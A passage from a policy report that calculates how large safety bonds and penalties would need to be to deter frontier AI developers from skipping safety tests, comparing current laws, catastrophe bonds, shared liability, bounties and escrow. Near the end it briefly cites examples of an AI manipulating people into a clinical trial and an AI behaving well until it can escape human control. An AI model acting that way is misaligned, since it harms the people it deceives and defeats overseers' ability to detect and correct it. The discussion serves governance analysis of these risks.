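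When a careful developer can also lose its bond, p in this formula must be the amount by which a violation raises the chance of forfeiture. For the developer with audits at d = 0.4 and f = 5%, that is 2.8 percentage points. The best bond is then about $1.2 billion, and roughly 18% of developers would still skip the tests. This calculation leaves out careful developers' losses. If forfeited money were wasted, counting those losses would make the best bond smaller.

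The formula also leaves out what violators gain. Polinsky and Shavell usually count these gains as benefits to society, though they mention that other writers object. Counting them here would lower the best bond at p = 0.1 from $599 million to about $537 million. Some violations are worth tolerating in Polinsky and Shavell's model too, because catching the last few offenders costs more than it saves.

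Holding the bond longer has a larger effect. If the regulator kept it for five years and p stayed at 0.1, the carrying cost would be about 25% and the best bond would fall to $277 million. The longer hold is worthwhile only if the extra years raise p enough to offset the added carrying cost.

The size of the harm affects the required bond much less than the probability of detection does, unless the harm is very large. If the violation did $20 billion of expected harm, the formula would give an $18 billion bond even at p = 0.005. So bonds can in principle still be useful against a potential catastrophe when detection is unlikely, but hardly any developer could post one that large.

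Improving audits is often cheaper than requiring larger bonds. Deterrence depends on p times B, so a 1% improvement in p lets the regulator cut the bond by 1% with no loss of deterrence. That improvement is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 1% of what developers pay to hold their bonds. At p = 0.02, that limit is about $0.7 million a year per developer. Raising p from 0.02 to 0.1 would save $79 million a year per developer, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 would save another $29 million.

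*Optimal Enforcement with Heterogeneous Private Costs of Punishment* gives another reason to prefer better detection. Raising the probability of detection can be better than imposing large penalties because the same penalty can deter some people too much and others too little. For example, a $600 million bond might exclude a small developer but have little effect on a very large one.

Money in an oversized bond may also go unused. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) simulated bonds that compensate people harmed by AI agents. Raising the bond from half of the maximum payout per claim to the full maximum cut uncompensated harm from 6,260 units to 4,760. Raising it further didn't reduce uncompensated harm any more, because each payout was capped. From the smallest bond to the largest, the share of the money in use fell from 67% to 3%. The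 simulation measured compensation, so it doesn't show whether larger bonds would have deterred more harm.

Under the formula, very poor audits must improve a great deal before a bond becomes useful. If p rises only from 0.001 to 0.004, the best bond is still zero and everyone still violates. However, the formula counts only deterrence, and an audit before release can also prevent harm directly. An auditor who finds half of the faults lets the regulator block those releases and prevent half of the harm, even without bonds.

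## Bonds and penalties proposed for frontier AI developers

The bonds calculated for hidden faults are hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Most penalties in existing AI laws are far smaller. The main laws on frontier AI rely on fines, and none requires a developer to post a bond that it would forfeit for a violation.

### Penalties in force or enacted by December 2026

The European Union has the heaviest penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It began in September by sending information requests to more than 30 companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

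California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Illinois copied New York's penalties, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives. Of the three states, only Illinois requires yearly outside audits of large developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

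| Law or agreement | Status | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can fine model providers since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same as New York |
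| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | None |

At the signing of the Illinois law, the state's attorney general said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" (Fisher Phillips, *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*).

The White House Accord commits six AI and chip companies to internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the accord sets no penalties. The outside auditors might find more violations, but a company that broke its promises would forfeit no money under the accord.

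California requires something closer to a bond for autonomous vehicles. Before testing them on public roads, a manufacturer must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance. The money compensates people hurt in crashes, so a manufacturer doesn't forfeit it for breaking a testing rule if nobody gets hurt.

### What an early release is worth

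Suppose a developer skips safety tests to release a model early, the early release is worth $650 million, and the probability of detection, p, is 0.25. A regulator can't take back the head start, so the bond has to be at least $650 million/0.25, or $2.6 billion, to deter the violation.

A gain of $650 million is small for the leading developers. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to a single source in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for its figure. At $65 billion a year, $650 million is less than four days' revenue. Releasing a model a month early would bring in that much if it raised that month's revenue by 12%, although some of the money would go to running the model.

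A $3 million state penalty has almost no effect on this decision. If p is 0.25, the penalty costs the developer $750,000 on average, and the state would have to prove almost 870 repeat violations to reach $2.6 billion. A New York bill would charge up to $3 million a day for a repeat violation, or $90 million over 30 days, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. At that maximum rate, a violation would have to last more than two years for the fines to reach $2.6 billion. A US Senate bill would charge up to $250,000 a day, or $7.5 million over 30 days.

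The EU's fines are much closer to the right size. A developer with a turnover of $65 billion could face a fine of $1.95 billion, which would outweigh the gain if p were at least one in three. But the law uses turnover from the previous financial year, and these companies are growing fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue was just over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). That would limit a fine in 2026 to about $600 million.

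The Commission's power to restrict market access could make up the difference. With a fine of $600 million, the developer would have to lose another $2 billion from the restriction. If Europe provided a fifth of the developer's $65 billion in yearly revenue, the restriction would have to last about eight weeks, or longer if the loss is measured in profit. The threat would deter developers only if they believed the Commission would cut off European businesses and consumers for that long.

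The $650 million figure could also be far too low, because being first might bring lasting commercial leadership. Gan models three AI labs that compete for this kind of lead and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the main version, a lab will accept another month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of total catastrophe risk, by at least 0.083. Each lab counts only a third of that benefit, so a month's lead is worth about 2.8% of everything the lab has at stake. For a developer worth an illustrative $1 trillion, that is about $28 billion, and the bond would have to be about $110 billion.

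Gan chose a value for the strength of competition that makes the labs in the model spend half their computing power on research, and did not measure how strongly labs actually compete. The $28 billion is therefore only an example of how much a fierce race could be worth.

At a carrying cost of 5%, a $2.6 billion bond costs $130 million a year. This is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $65 billion, but 26% for one that earns $500 million, the revenue at which New York's strictest duties begin. The smaller developer would probably gain less from an early release. If its gain were also 1% of its revenue, a $20 million bond would be enough. A single bond for the whole industry would therefore either exclude small developers or fail to deter large ones.

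### Who would lose the money

Several proposals would put more money at risk than the current laws do, but often it isn't the developer's money.

| Proposal | Who loses the money | What triggers the loss | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe bond | Outside investors | A disaster that fits the contract's terms | A yearly coupon, which rises if its safety rating is poor |
| AI risk bond | Outside investors | A bad outcome that the developer defines in advance | A yield that depends on how risky investors think its AI is |
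| Shared residual liability | Rival developers | Damages larger than the responsible developer can pay | Everything it can afford |
| Fine-insured bounty | The violator's insurer | Proof of a violation | Premiums |
| Escrow between states | The state that made a promise | A broken promise | Nothing, unless its own assets are in the escrow |

### Bonds that investors would lose

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. As with other catastrophe bonds, investors would lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happened. Developers would pay them a yearly coupon in return.

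Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. They think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

The proposed bonds carry a surcharge that depends on an independent safety index, to give developers a reason to be careful. Suppose a poor rating raised a developer's coupon from 10% to 14%. A developer with a fifth of the market would have $100 million of collateral under the higher estimate, and would pay an extra $4 million a year. In a $5 billion market, its share would be $1 billion and the surcharge $40 million a year. But the rating falls only if the assessors notice that the developer has cut corners.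 If they notice a quarter of the time, deterring a violation worth $650 million to the developer requires a surcharge that totals $2.6 billion, which would take 65 years to collect at $40 million a year.

The cover could even weaken deterrence, because investors' money would pay claims that the developer might otherwise have to pay itself.

Reti and Weil discuss another objection, which applies if bonds pay out when AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a threshold. This would avoid disputes about whose model caused the harm, but careful developers would share the cost of a careless one's failure. They reply that the surcharge would still differ between developers. The incentive to be careful would then depend almost entirely on the safety index, and its assessors would have as much trouble finding hidden faults as any other auditor.

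Reti and Weil also suggest that investors' refusal to buy the bonds at plausible prices would be a sign that the risk is higher than regulators had assumed. But investors might refuse just because they dislike an asset that loses money when technology shares crash. Reti and Weil recognise this problem and suggest that buyers could bet against technology shares at the same time.

AI risk bonds are a variant in which the developer chooses the trigger. Accredited auditors rate the developer's safety practices, and investors demand a higher yield if they think its AI is more dangerous or know less about it. Supporters expect investors to also demand a higher yield if the trigger is too narrow.

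Investors would probably do the opposite, because they lose money only when the trigger is met. Suppose a safe investment pays 5% and investors care only about average returns. They would want a yield of about 7.1% on a bond with a 2% yearly chance of losing everything, but only about 6.1% if the chance were 1%. A developer could get the lower yield by making a disaster half as likely, or by changing the contract so that half as many disasters met the trigger. A regulator would therefore have to set the trigger, or at least a minimum standard for it.

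The developer would also pay the auditors, which would give them a reason to be lenient. Supporters reply that a neutral body could assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool and forbid them to sell other services to the developers they rate. This would remove much of the temptation, but it wouldn't make the auditors better at finding faults.

### Making rivals pay

No single developer could pay for a very large catastrophe. Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible firm can't. A firm's share would depend on its riskiness, which a regulator could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. US states have similar schemes for insurers that become insolvent.

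Suppose five developers can each pay $200 billion, and skipping certain tests adds one percentage point to the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. This adds $10 billion in expected harm. A developer that skips the tests bears $2 billion of it with or without the scheme, because it can't pay more than $200 billion. Under the scheme, its four rivals bear the other $8 billion instead of the victims, so the rivals have a strong reason to stop it from skipping the tests. Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety techniques, agreeing on common standards and insuring each other, as many large US law firms do.

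But a developer can't normally see a rival's test results or unreleased models. Friedman suggests that developers could agree to third-party audits, perhaps with an exemption from competition law. The scheme would then depend on how many violations the auditors found. The formula for dividing the costs wouldn't reveal violations either. Two developers with the same computing power, model size and revenue would owe the same share even if only one had run its tests.

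The main objection is moral hazard, since a developer may take more risks if its rivals will pay for them. Friedman replies that rivals would pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money, so it would have as much to lose as it does now. This answers the objection, but it also means the scheme adds nothing to the developer's own potential loss, so any extra deterrence has to come from its rivals.

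Friedman worries that bankrupting a developer could backfire if the developer were close to a safety breakthrough or if less careful firms bought its assets. Rivals could instead start paying earlier and treat the money as a loan to the developer, which would still bear the cost eventually if it survives and has to repay them.

### Paying people to report violations

The economist Robin Hanson proposed fine-insured bounties, in which anyone who proves an offence collects the fine and everyone must carry insurance that can pay it. This is the closest of these proposals to a safety bond, because the violation itself triggers the payment and the money is available in advance.

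*How large should an extinction bounty be?*, an article on the Extinction Bounties website, applies Hanson's rule, which sets the fine at the expected harm divided by the probability of detection. If each life is valued at $10 million and 8.2 billion people are alive, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction has an expected harm of $82 billion. With a 25% probability of detection, the fine would be $328 billion. The article acknowledges that fines on this scale are far too large to impose.

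It argues that a much smaller fine would be enough, such as $1 million for anyone caught developing a new frontier model, because skilled researchers have plenty of other careers. If some were willing to pay $1 million to continue, bounty hunters could file another claim for each further day of work.

This reply bases the penalty on what each person gains instead of on the harm. If the chance of being caught is 25%, a single $1 million fine deters a researcher who would gain less than $250,000. Some researchers might gain more than that, and an employer could offer to pay their fines. Daily fines are harder to pay, since a thousand employees caught by bounty hunters and fined $1 million a day each would owe $3 billion after three days.

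The article calls for an end to all frontier development, and many employees would know if their company continued it. Many would also know if their company had skipped its safety tests, and a bounty of even 1% of a $2.6 billion fine would pay $26 million for reporting it. Bounties could therefore raise p substantially for violations that employees know about, but they would do little about faults that nobody has noticed.

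Bounty hunters who keep the whole fine may also enforce the law too aggressively or frame innocent people, as private enforcers and corrupt inspectors might. When fines accrue daily, an employee who discovers a violation can earn more by waiting to report it. The possibility that a colleague might report it first would discourage waiting, and a fixed reward paid from the fine would remove the reason to wait.

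As with surety bonds, a flat premium would remove the deterrent, so the insurers in Hanson's scheme would have to watch their customers closely.

### Escrow between states

A government may also need to show that it won't misuse advanced AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. Without that reassurance, rivals might attack first. One option is for the United States to deposit money, computer chips or other assets with a third party and forfeit them if it breaks its promise.

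Such a violation would usually be easy to detect, unlike a hidden fault in a model. Patell and Guest identify three other difficulties.

They first ask when the United States should get its assets back. If the date were fixed, it could wait until then and attack the next day. One solution is to keep chips in another country indefinitely and let the United States use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This would also lower the carrying cost, since the chips would stay in use. But the deposit would lose value as the chips aged, so the United States would have to keep replacing them.

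It is also unclear how large the deposit should be. A sum that is enormous today might seem trivial to a country that advanced AI had made much richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using assets that AI can't make more abundant, such as historical artefacts. Fixed penalties for developers have a similar weakness, since the $3 million penalty in New York's law matters less to a developer as its revenue grows.

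Finally, a country with overwhelming military power might take its assets back by force. The holder could destroy them as soon as an attack began, so the United States would have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time, which is harder but not impossible. Patell and Guest describe escrow as speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today.

### Gains a developer can cover and harms it cannot

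The size of a developer's bond depends heavily on whether the regulator bases it on the gain or the harm. Friedman gives estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The table assumes p = 0.25 and a carrying cost of 5%. The added chances of disaster are illustrative.

| Basis for the bond | Gain or expected harm | Bond needed | Carrying cost per year |
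|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from an early release | $650 million | $2.6 billion | $130 million |
| 1% added chance of a disaster like Katrina | $1.25 billion | $5 billion | $250 million |
| 1% added chance of a loss like the pandemic's | $160 billion | $640 billion | $32 billion |
| One-in-a-million added chance of extinction | $82 billion | $328 billion | $16.4 billion |

The largest developers could probably afford the first two bonds. Even if a developer could raise the $640 billion for the third, maintaining it would cost about half of a $65 billion yearly revenue. So for the worst risks, the only realistic bond is one based on the developer's gain from the violation. It can deter the violation, but it would pay for only a tiny part of the damage if the developer went ahead.

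A bond, like any penalty based on the gain from a violation, fails to deter if the regulator underestimates that gain. For example, a $2.6 billion bond would not be enough if an early release were actually worth $1 billion.

A catastrophe could also destroy whoever was supposed to collect the penalty. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that courts might stop working after a much smaller disaster. Any penalty that depends on the catastrophe happening is useless in these cases, which affects catastrophe bonds and shared liability most.

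A bond for the violation itself can still work if someone finds the violation before it causes a catastrophe. Suppose inspectors discover it at a rate of 10% a year, and it has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The inspectors will find it first about 91% of the time (10/11), so the risk of catastrophe lowers the expected forfeiture by only 9%. But if the catastrophe is the first sign of the violation, the developer never forfeits anything, so no bond is large enough to deter it.

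### Penalties for warning shots

Weil proposes punishing smaller failures that could easily have been much worse. In one example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects. Weil would make the company pay for those injuries and for having risked a far larger disaster by using the system.

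This works only if such warning shots are common enough. Let c be the chance of a catastrophe that does harm H, let n be the number of warning shots for each catastrophe, and let A be the most that the developer can pay. The chance of a warning shot is nc, so the developer's expected penalty is at most ncA. To cover the expected harm, cH, this requires

H ≤ nA.

Weil gives two examples, one with 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe and one with ten. If a developer can pay $10 billion, the penalties could cover a catastrophe of up to $10 trillion in the first example and $100 billion in the second. These limits assume that every warning shot leads to a penalty. If only a quarter do, the limits fall to $2.5 trillion and $25 billion.

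However, Weil's test is stricter than necessary to stop a particular violation. The penalty only has to outweigh the developer's gain, given how much the violation raises the chance of a punished warning shot.

| Rise in the chance of a punished warning shot | Penalty needed to outweigh a $650 million gain |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | $6.5 billion |
| 5 percentage points | $13 billion |
| 0.1 percentage points | $650 billion |

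This calculation doesn't include the number of warning shots per catastrophe. Even if there were only ten, the penalty could deter a developer from skipping tests that prevent many warning shots, but not from skipping tests that mainly prevent faults that rarely cause minor failures.

Courts would also struggle to set penalties based on the risk of a worse incident. The attack on Hugging Face and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal in 2026 might count as warning shots. If a court thought similar behaviour had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion loss, it would add $1.6 billion to the damages. At 1 in 1,000, it would add $16 billion. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten or more. Penalties this large would also discourage developers from looking for their own failures, as large bonds can.

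More fundamentally, the faults that cause minor failures may not be the ones that lead to catastrophes. Weil notes that a more capable AI system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Penalties for warning shots give developers a reason to fix systems that misbehave early, but not necessarily those that wait for such a chance. The penalties might even encourage a developer to train away the visible failures and leave the underlying fault in place.

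If warning shots are rare, Weil says governments may need to approve AI models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. Approval doesn't depend on collecting money after a disaster. But the approving agency would still have to find any hidden fault before release, or at least reject a model if its developer couldn't show that it was safe.
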